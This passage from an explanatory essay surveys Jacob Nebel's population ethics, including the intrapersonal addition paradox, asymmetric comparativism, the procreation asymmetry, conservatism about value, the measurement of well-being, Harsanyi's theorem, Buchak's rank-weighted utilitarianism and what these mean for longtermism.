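| 5 | all, better mediocre lives | all, better mediocre lives |

Option 2 is better than option 1 for everyone who might exist, since a small enough risk of a slightly bad life is worth taking for a better life. Options 3 and 5 each replace bad lives with good ones. Surprisingly, option 4 is also better than option 3 for each person who might exist. It improves the mediocre lives but gives the group bad lives instead of excellent ones, and any given person is very unlikely to be drawn for the group and much more likely to exist because one of the unlikely states is actual. Option 5 guarantees a vast population of mediocre lives, and by transitivity it is better than ten billion excellent ones.

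This makes Weak Pareto for Equal Risk the obvious premise to reject. Kosonen (2021), in *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, rejects it by treating very small probabilities as zero. In Lottery, each person's one-in-a-million chance of a wonderful life might be small enough to ignore for that person. But ten billion people are certain to have such lives, so we can't ignore those lives when we compare the options overall. Lottery can therefore be worse for each person without being worse overall.

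This reply depends on which probabilities are small enough to ignore. If a guaranteed mediocre life is better for Sally than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a wonderful one, and one in a thousand is too large to ignore, Nebel's argument works with that probability instead. Discounting small probabilities is also a problem for longtermists, because a donor who reduces the risk of extinction by one in a billion may have to treat that reduction as nothing.

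Another reason to reject the Pareto principle is that wonderful lives may contain things that have value beyond their value to the people living those lives. Nebel suggests that we may care about the existence of loving relationships and creative work more than about the people who enjoy them. That would explain why we accept a mediocre life for Sally's sake but not a world of such lives. He finds this explanation uncomfortable because it treats people as containers for the things we value. Francis thinks anyone who rejects the repugnant conclusion must accept that excellent lives have impersonal value of this kind, but is inclined to keep the Pareto principle and accept the repugnant conclusion.

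### Goods that depend on existing

If a life worth living is better for a person than never existing, we seem to have some moral reason to create happy people for their own sake, which many people deny. If existence can never be better or worse for anyone than never existing, then creating someone who will only suffer isn't worse for her, which also seems wrong. *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence* (Nebel 2019) explores an intermediate position, *asymmetric comparativism*, on which a miserable life is worse for a person than never existing, but a happy life is incommensurable with never existing rather than better for her. Nebel aims to explain how this could be true and doesn't claim to prove it.

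Nebel's explanation starts with conditional desires, such as wanting to scratch your nose if it itches. This desire is satisfied if your nose itches and you scratch it, frustrated if it itches and you can't scratch it, and cancelled if it never itches. It is rational to prefer cancellation to frustration, but you needn't prefer an itch that you can scratch to no itch at all. Nebel proposes that some things are good for us in the same conditional way. Having such a good is better than lacking it when the condition holds, but it needn't be better than the condition never holding.

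He applies this first to early death. An asteroid might kill everyone tomorrow, including Ziggy, who has just been conceived, and Addie, who is twenty. If it misses, both will live to eighty. If their lives would be happy, many people think the asteroid would be worse for Addie, although Ziggy would lose twenty more years. But if their lives would be miserable, the asteroid would be better for Ziggy than for Addie, because it would spare him more suffering. The philosopher Jeff McMahan explains the first judgment by arguing that Ziggy lacks psychological connection to his future self, but that would also give Ziggy less interest in avoiding future misery.

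Conditional goods, which are good for someone only if she meets some condition, can explain both judgments. Satisfying an ambition may be good for someone only if she has ever had it, and friendship may be good only for someone with the capacity to love. Ziggy's death would cancel such goods because he would never meet the conditions. Addie already meets them, so death would frustrate these goods by making Addie miss out on them. A long, miserable life would frustrate them for Ziggy too, since he would come to meet the conditions but still lack the goods, so he is better off dying before they apply to him.

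Asymmetric comparativism is the view that existing can be worse for a person than never existing, but not better. It follows if everything good for a person depends on a condition that can be met only if she exists. Never existing cancels all these goods, and that is no worse for her than a life that satisfies them but better than a life that frustrates them.

Nebel's later doubts about incommensurability count against this view. If a miserable life is worse than never existing, the two are comparable, which makes it harder to explain why a happy life is not also comparable to never existing. The explanation also counts the mere lack of a good as frustration whenever its condition holds. By that standard, even very happy lives contain many frustrations, which leads to the charge that the view is antinatalist, or opposed to having children.

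The objection is that every ordinary life is in some respects worse than never existing, and in no respect better. Creating a person who will probably be happy could turn out worse for her but not better. Creating a million happy people and one miserable person would be worse for the miserable person and better for nobody. If an option that is worse in some respect and better in none must be worse overall, having children is very hard to justify.

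Nebel rejects that last principle. If existing and not existing are incommensurable, it leads to a cycle, as in this case from *An Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*:

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 5 | never exists |
| B | never exists | 10 | 5 |
| C | 5 | never exists | 10 |

B is better than A in state 2 and worse in no state. Likewise, C is better than B in state 3, and A is better than C in state 1. If that were enough to make one prospect better than another overall, B would be better than A, C better than B, and A better than C, which is a cycle.

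This defeats the objection as stated but doesn't explain what justifies creating the million happy people at the expense of the miserable one. Nebel mentions some theories that might explain this but doesn't choose between them.

### The procreation asymmetry

In his 2025 Parfit Memorial Lecture, Nebel focused on what we are required to do. The abstract in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *2025 Parfit Memorial Lecture* (2025) states the *procreation asymmetry* as the claim that it is wrong to create people whose lives will be bad, but not morally required to create people whose lives will be good. According to Heller's summary of the talk, *2025 Parfit Memorial Lecture* (2025), Nebel accepted that adding happy people makes the world better and denied only that we must do it. "Must" and "ought" can differ, as when a sign says that employees must wash their hands, although everybody ought to.

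The main puzzle has three options. The numbers here are illustrative:

| Option | Ann | Ten people called Bob |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 5 | never exist |
| Unequal Big | 6 | 1 each |
| Equal Big | 5 | 5 each |

It seems wrong to choose Unequal Big when Equal Big is available, since the Bobs would gain far more than Ann would lose. It also seems that if Small is permissible, Unequal Big must be too, because it benefits Ann and adds only happy people. So Small is wrong, and we must choose Equal Big. Equal Big is Small with ten extra happy people, so we are required to create them after all.

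Nebel's solution is that an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody. An act wrongs a person if she would have been better off under an option that is better overall, unless the only way to make her better off would wrong someone else whom the act does not wrong. Unequal Big wrongs the Bobs, because Equal Big is better overall and better for them. Small leaves Ann worse off than Unequal Big would, but it doesn't wrong her, because making her better off would wrong the Bobs. Small and Equal Big are therefore both permissible.

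As Heller describes it, this rule makes the permissibility of an option depend on what else is available. If we remove Equal Big, the Bobs have no complaint against Unequal Big, and choosing Small wrongs Ann. We would then have to create ten people with lives at level 1 to give Ann one extra unit of well-being, but we would be permitted not to create them if we could also give them much better lives. A defender can reply that we create them for Ann's sake in the first case, but the result is still odd.

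### Reasons to preserve what exists

Nebel has also defended a bias towards valuable things that already exist. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's principle that we have reason to preserve such things even when we could replace them with something equally good or better. For example, in the Book of Job, God allows Satan to kill Job's children and later gives him ten more, but Job still has reason to regret the exchange. Nebel applies the principle to cultures and institutions as well as people, and argues that it can make a preference for the status quo rational. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, presents a narrower principle based on what is good for the thing itself, which says that if something is worth caring about for its own sake, the fact that it would be better off surviving counts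 in favour of preserving it. This principle gives us no reason to create more such things, assuming that coming into existence isn't better for them than never existing.

### Preventing extinction

These views have different implications for human extinction, though working them out takes some inference. Suppose again that ten trillion people will live after us if we avoid extinction. If a happy life is better for a person than never existing, these possible people have a great deal to lose. If we also accept the other premises of the argument about Sally, a large enough future of mediocre lives would be better than a smaller future of excellent lives.

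If asymmetric comparativism is true, extinction isn't worse for the happy people who would never exist, and it is better for anyone whose life would have been miserable. Under the person-affecting restriction, the case for preventing extinction then rests mainly on how it would affect people alive today. An asteroid that killed all of them would be terrible, but the fact that trillions of happy people might have followed would not make it worse.

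Nebel rejects that restriction in his argument about the twins Cat and Dana, and the lecture treats adding happy people as an improvement. Ten trillion happy lives can then make survival far better, even if existing isn't better for the people who live them. But the duty to bring those lives about becomes weaker. If everyone alive freely chose to have no children, and nobody was worse off as a result, the choice would wrong nobody and so would be permissible.

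A preventable catastrophe is different because it has victims. Suppose stopping an asteroid would do people alive today more harm than good in total. Letting it hit would be better if we counted only their well-being, but stopping it may be much better overall once we include future people. The people it would kill could then complain if we let it hit, unless saving them would wrong someone else. On Nebel's rule, the value of future lives can therefore create a duty to people who already exist.

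Conservatism adds a reason to prevent humanity's destruction that doesn't depend on creating happy people. If humanity and its cultures are worth caring about for their own sake, and survival is good for them, we have reason to preserve them even if something equally valuable would replace them. But because this reason is about preserving what we have, it doesn't grow in proportion to the number of future people. It may also stop applying at some point. Nebel allows that prolonging a conversation or a musical performance beyond its proper end may not be good for it, and he notes that on some views the same is true of a life. A conservative who wants humanity to last for millions of years would need to explain why lasting that long is good for humanity.

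## Whether well-being can be measured and added

Calculations about the value of future lives add one person's well-being to another's. We can always add the numbers, but the total may not stand for anything. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, diamond's number, 10, is the sum of topaz's 8 and gypsum's 2, but diamond is not as hard as topaz and gypsum combined. In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel asks whether well-being is more like hardness or length, which can be meaningfully added.

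### Laying rods end to end

We can add lengths because we can lay rods end to end. Measurement theorists call this kind of operation concatenation and write it *a* ∘ *b*. It behaves like addition if and only if the relation "at least as long as" meets five conditions. Two of them are transitivity and completeness, and the other three are:

1. Associativity: *a* ∘ (*b* ∘ *c*) is as long as (*a* ∘ *b*) ∘ *c*.
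2. Independence: *a* is at least as long as *b* if and only if *a* ∘ *c* is at least as long as *b* ∘ *c*, and likewise with *c* in front.
3. The Archimedean condition: if *a* is longer than *b*, then for any *c* and *d* there is some number *n* such that *n* copies of *a* joined to *c* are at least as long as *n* copies of *b* joined to *d*. So no rod is infinitely longer than another.

We can then give each rod a number *u* so that longer rods get higher numbers and *u*(*a* ∘ *b*) = *u*(*a*) + *u*(*b*). Any other assignment that works is a constant multiple of this one, just as a rod's length in centimetres is 100 times its length in metres, so this is a ratio scale. Its zero is fixed, because anything that makes no difference when joined to something else must get zero.

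Celsius is an interval scale, on which the zero is arbitrary. We can add changes in temperature but not temperatures themselves, so two rooms at 2°C do not have a combined temperature of 4°C. If well-being is like this, we can add people's gains and losses, but we can't meaningfully compare totals for populations of different sizes. Suppose ten people are at level 10 and thirty others are at level 5. The larger group has the higher total, 150 against 100. If we move the zero up by 4, the larger group's total falls to 30 and the smaller group's to 60, so the smaller group now has the higher total.

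Nebel argues that we can't establish a zero for well-being just by choosing one, such as the value of never existing, or of a life whose addition makes the world neither better nor worse. Calling a level zero doesn't make it zero, just as water at 0°C doesn't have zero temperature. We would need some reason to think that people at the chosen level have no well-being, and concatenation would supply one.

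### What could play the part of the rods

One way to add well-being is to join stretches of a life. Your well-being plus mine is then the value of a life that starts with a stretch as good as your whole life and continues with one as good as mine. Independence implies that the order of the stretches doesn't matter, so a life that gets steadily better is no better than the same stretches in reverse. It also implies that years of training to be an astronaut are worth no more if they lead to a flight into space than if equally good but unrelated years follow. The Archimedean condition implies that McTaggart's oyster-like life, if long enough, is better than any wonderful human life. Dropping only that condition is not enough, because if a wonderful life is better than any number of drab stretches, and we can cut it into equally good minutes, then by Jensen's argument each of those minutes is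 also better than any number of drab stretches.

Population ethics suggests combining well-being by putting whole lives side by side, but this requires a quantity that grows with the population. If that quantity is the goodness of the population, we have assumed the total view. Egalitarians, who often say that they care about total well-being as well as equality, would have to reject independence (the condition that adding the same group to two populations doesn't change which is better), because the addition can create inequality in one population and not the other. If the quantity is the amount of well-being that a population contains, we have assumed that such an amount exists, which is the question at issue. Density, for example, doesn't add up in this way, so even a very large pile of feathers doesn't contain as much of it as an anvil. If the quantity is how good the lives are for the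 people living them, it doesn't grow with numbers. When every life in one population is better than every life in another, the first seems better for its members than the second is for its members, however large the second is.

Nebel next imagines one person living all the lives in turn, such as Britney Spears's and then Napoleon's, with no memory of the earlier ones. The philosopher C. I. Lewis proposed a similar test in 1946. On this approach, the total is still good *for* somebody, but the test assumes that a person could survive from one life to the next, which some theories of personal identity deny. It also implies that if your life is good, living it again and again is always better for you. And it seems worse to spend one life fighting for justice and the next destroying what you achieved than to do the damage first and repair it afterwards, although independence implies that the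 order makes no difference.

These proposals also treat the value of a life as fixed whatever happens around it, an assumption that Nebel's last candidate drops. It starts from the propositions that are good or bad for a person in the most basic way, such as *that she is happy now*, and joins them with "and". The problem is that a happy childhood and a sad adulthood may together be worse than the sum of the two, because the life gets worse over time. G. E. Moore called such wholes organic unities. Nebel counts the decline as a third basic fact, then replaces all three with equally good or bad facts that don't interact. To add well-being across people, we find suitable substitutes for everybody's facts that could all be true together of a single person.

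This avoids the earlier objections, but it requires very many substitutes. If the most important goods consist in how the parts of a life fit together, there may be no non-interacting facts that are equally good. On an extremely holistic theory, the only basic facts are complete descriptions of the world, and no two of them can both be true.

Nebel concludes that philosophers cannot take the sum of well-being for granted. He says he does not know whether the sum exists, or whether ethics needs it. Some theories of well-being fit easily with the commitments above. For instance, a hedonist who thinks that only the quality and duration of experiences matter has little reason to object to joining stretches of a life.

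Nebel's own two-dimensional total view also requires a way of combining amounts of well-being, comparable to combining lengths by laying rods end to end. Generalised versions of measurement theory use lists of numbers and can do without completeness or the Archimedean condition, but they still need such an operation.

Even if well-being can be added, it doesn't follow that more of it is always better. Nebel, in *Extensive measurement in social choice*, grants that individual well-being satisfies the five conditions and asks what else would establish classical utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total well-being. He proves that it is the only rule meeting four further requirements:

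- If one outcome is better for everyone, it is better overall.
- The ranking of outcomes depends only on how well off people are in them, in a suitably restricted sense.
- It doesn't matter who has which level of well-being.
- The overall ranking of outcomes satisfies the five conditions too.

Most opponents of the total view will reject the last requirement because it makes overall goodness behave like length. That already excludes views on which equality matters or no number of mediocre lives outweighs enough excellent ones.

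### Utils and shmutils

Many economists and philosophers use numbers for well-being without asking what the sum of those numbers means, but they insist that a ranking of outcomes must not depend on the unit of measurement. Nebel (2021) examines this requirement in *Utils and Shmutils*, a review of the legal scholar Matthew Adler's 2019 book *Measuring Social Welfare*. In Adler's framework, a measure assigns a number to each person's well-being in each outcome, and a rule then ranks the resulting lists of numbers.

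If well-being has a ratio scale, multiplying every number by the same positive constant seems to change only the unit. Adler infers that such multiplication must never change the ranking, a requirement Nebel calls *multiplicative invariance*. This requirement excludes several views that people have defended on ethical grounds.

Multiplicative invariance rules out critical-level utilitarianism, on which adding a person makes things better only if her well-being exceeds some positive critical level. Suppose the level is 5, Ann is at 10, and we could add Bob at 1. Adding him makes things worse. Now multiply everyone's well-being by ten, so that Ann is at 100 and Bob would be at 10. Bob would then be above the critical level, so adding him makes things better. Multiplicative invariance requires the ranking to stay the same.

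Nebel's reply is that well-being levels are not bare numbers. They are quantities with units, like 5 kilograms, and so is the critical level. Call the original unit a util, and let one util equal ten shmutils:

| Case | Bob's well-being | Critical level | Effect of adding Bob |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original case | 1 util | 5 utils | −4 utils |
| Same case, new unit | 10 shmutils | 50 shmutils | −40 shmutils |
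| Everyone ten times better off | 10 utils | 5 utils | +5 utils |

Changing the unit doesn't change the verdict, because −4 utils and −40 shmutils are the same quantity. The verdict changes only if Bob's life is actually ten times better, which is not odd. Similarly, water boils at 100°C, but this doesn't make Celsius the only correct temperature scale, and we don't expect water to stay liquid when its temperature in degrees doubles.

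The same reply helps prioritarians, who favour the worse off. Adler favours a family of prioritarian rules, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, because they satisfy multiplicative invariance. One of them adds up twice the square root of each person's well-being. It is undefined if anyone has a life worth not living, since negative numbers have no real square roots. No prioritarian rule of the continuous kind Adler wants can satisfy multiplicative invariance if well-being can be negative as well as positive.

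Kolm–Pollak rules handle negative levels of well-being by adding up −e<sup>−*w*/*λ*</sup>, where *w* is a person's well-being and *λ* is a fixed quantity of well-being. With two people both at *λ*, the total is about −0.736. With one at half *λ* and the other at twice *λ*, it is about −0.742, so the equal outcome is slightly better. If we halve everyone's well-being, the totals become about −1.213 and −1.147, so the unequal outcome is better. Adler rejects these rules because such reversals violate multiplicative invariance. On Nebel's account, the reversals reflect a real change in how well off people are.

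This reply removes an objection to these views but gives no reason to believe them. Each view requires a constant, such as a critical level of 5 utils, and we may have no independent evidence that such a constant exists. Nebel grants that this makes them less simple and so counts against them. But physicists accept a gravitational constant because their best theory requires one, and he thinks an attractive enough ethical theory could justify a constant in the same way.

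By treating well-being like mass, Nebel had assumed that we can add, multiply and divide it, which *The Sum of Well-Being* puts in doubt. In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel (2023) therefore starts from degrees of well-being themselves and states separately what relations hold among them. In the sparsest case that allows comparisons between people, we can say who is better off but not by how much. Even then, a rule can give special importance to some level of well-being. It might first favour the outcome with more people above that level, then break ties by looking at the worst off. This rule violates the invariance condition that theorists usually attach to merely ordinal well-being, yet it uses only comparisons of better and worse off.

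Nebel still thinks that, other things being equal, a theory without special levels is preferable. So invariance becomes one consideration among others, and a critical-level view has to be judged on its ethical merits. That seems right, since the supposed proof against it depended on stating the critical level without a unit.

### Harsanyi's theorem

There is a well-known route to adding that starts from risk instead of concatenation. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a fixed population choosing among lotteries, and assumed that:

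- each person's ranking of the lotteries, by how good they are for that person, satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory;
- the overall ranking satisfies those axioms too;
- a lottery that is at least as good for everyone, and better for someone, is better overall.

We can therefore represent the overall ranking as a weighted sum of individual utilities, *W* = *a*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub> + … + *a*<sub>n</sub>*u*<sub>n</sub>, where each person's utility *u* is a number whose expected value is higher the better a lottery is for that person.

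The weights in Harsanyi's theorem have caused a long dispute because its assumptions don't compare one person's well-being with another's, yet its formula trades one person's gain against another's loss. Most philosophers and economists conclude that the theorem either presupposes such comparisons or somehow produces them. Nebel's *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022) defends Harsanyi's own view that the theorem needs no interpersonal comparisons, by treating the weights as constants with units.

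Suppose we measure Ann's well-being in "anns" and Bob's in "bobs", with weights of 3 units of overall value per ann and 2 per bob. A policy that raises Ann's well-being by 4 anns and lowers Bob's by 5 bobs adds 12 units and removes 10, so it is better overall. If we halve the size of an ann, Ann gains 8 of the new units at a weight of 1.5, which is still 12. We can do this calculation without saying whether Ann gained more than Bob lost, just as a shopper can add the price of two kilos of apples to the price of a litre of milk without deciding whether a kilo is more than a litre.

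This still allows a weighted sum, but the total view also requires comparing benefits between people. To say that equal benefits to Ann and Bob count equally, we have to know when their benefits are equal.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, that Harsanyi's utilities may not measure well-being. The utilities are constructed to fit rankings of lotteries, and a person's well-being might not rise in proportion to them. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, answers that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not pick out one precise quantity. On her view, Harsanyi was therefore free to define the word precisely in his own way and ask whether utilitarianism is true in that sense. But someone who thinks we have a firm independent grasp of how much better one life is than another will not accept this answer.

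### Buchak's rank-weighted view

Harsanyi also argued that we should choose as we would behind a veil of ignorance, with an equal chance of being anyone. An observer who maximises expected well-being will then favour the highest average. The philosopher Lara Buchak also uses the veil but argues that the observer should be averse to risk and give extra weight to the possibility of being one of the worse off, which leads to *rank-weighted utilitarianism*.

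In the version that Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, uses for illustration, we rank *n* people from best off to worst off and calculate

(1·*w*<sub>1</sub> + 3·*w*<sub>2</sub> + … + (2*n* − 1)·*w*<sub>n</sub>) / *n*².

For two people, this is a quarter of the better-off person's well-being plus three quarters of the worse-off person's. An outcome with both people at 2 has a value of 2, while one with levels of 4 and 0 has a value of 1.

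The view seems to offer a way around Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose one policy gives two people 3 each, and another gives 8 to one of them, chosen by a coin toss, and nothing to the other. If people maximise expected well-being, both prefer the gamble, although it is certain to produce a distribution that is worse on the rank-weighted view. If they are as averse to risk as Buchak's observer, both prefer the safe policy, and their preferences no longer conflict with the rank-weighted view.

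Nebel shows that it returns in other cases. In this table, Cat and Dan face two equally likely states, and the last two columns weight each person's worse result by three quarters:

| Option | State 1 (Cat, Dan) | State 2 (Cat, Dan) | Value in each state | For Cat | For Dan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 32, 32 | 38 | 26 |
| D | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 29, 39 | 39 | 29 |
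| E | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 26, 38 | 32 | 32 |
| F | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31, 31 | 31 | 31 |

If society first values the distribution in each state and then applies the same aversion to risk, C has a value of 32 and D has a value of 31.5, so society chooses C. But D is better for both people on any plausible theory of risk, not just Buchak's, because Cat faces 32 or 60 instead of 32 or 56, and Dan faces 28 or 32 instead of 24 or 32.

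Society could instead work out how good each option is for each person and then apply the rank weights to those results. E then scores higher than D, 32 to 31.5, even though D produces the better distribution in every state.

Nebel argues that the veil of ignorance supports neither procedure. An observer who doesn't know the state of the world or who they are faces four equally likely possibilities and should simply weight them 1, 3, 5 and 7. Under this rule, F scores 31, while C and E each score 30. Yet C has a better distribution than F in each state, and E is better than F for each person. The procedure that best fits Buchak's argument therefore has both faults.

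The trouble arises because the rank-weighted view rejects separability. This means there are two distributions, A and B, where A is better if one unaffected group is present and B is better if a different group is. Suppose a coin toss decides which group is present. We could choose A with the first group and B with the second, or the reverse. The first option is better however the coin lands, but each person has the same chances under both. Nebel notes that this conflict affects standard egalitarian views too.

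An egalitarian could reply that inequality is bad even when it is bad for nobody, so we may sometimes override what everyone prefers. Buchak cannot easily give this reply, because Buchak (2022), in *Relative priority*, maintains that inequality is not in itself bad and that the good of the relatively worse off weighs more. Someone who accepts the formula on other grounds can still give up one of the two principles, so Nebel's case is strongest against Buchak's argument from the veil. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, also attacks that argument, but by rejecting the assumption that the parties should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

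### What longtermist calculations need

Nebel does not apply these results to longtermism, but they have some fairly direct implications for it. If two possible futures contain the same number of people, an interval scale that allows comparisons between people is enough to add up the differences in well-being between the futures, because moving the zero changes both totals equally. A longtermist who wants to improve the quality of future lives without changing their number therefore needs no natural zero.

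Preventing extinction changes how many people will ever live, so the choice of zero matters. Harsanyi's original theorem doesn't help here, because it applies only to a fixed population. But the longtermist may not need a true sum of well-being. If an extra life at some level makes things neither better nor worse, we can add up how far each life is above or below that level. In the example of the two groups, moving the zero up by 4 moves this neutral level from 0 to −4, and the totals stay at 100 and 150.

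This depends on rejecting the demand for invariance, and it has a price. Once the neutral level is an ethical assumption and not something we can read off the structure of well-being, we have to argue about where it lies. Take again the cut in extinction risk that adds ten billion lives in expectation:

| Average future life | Neutral level at 0 utils | Neutral level at 5 utils |
| --- | --- | --- |
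| 10 utils | +100 billion utils | +50 billion utils |
| 4 utils | +40 billion utils | −10 billion utils |

With the higher level, the stakes are still enormous, but preventing extinction makes things worse if future lives are only modestly good and nothing else is at stake.

The prioritarian Kolm–Pollak formula gives every life a negative value, so if we added it up across populations of different sizes, every extra life would make things worse. One repair is to subtract the weighted value of a neutral life from that of each life, as Adler has done with a different formula. If a neutral life is at zero and *λ* is 10 utils, a life at 10 utils contributes about 0.63, and no life can contribute more than 1. A life a hundred times better would therefore be worth less than 1.6 times as much. Total value can still grow without limit as people are added, and seven lives at 1 util outweigh one at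 10, where the total view would require more than ten. So this form of prioritarianism needs fewer barely good lives than the total view does to reach the repugnant conclusion.

The rank-weighted formula gives the opposite result if we extend it to populations of different sizes. Because it is a weighted average, ten trillion extra people at the same level as everyone else would add nothing.
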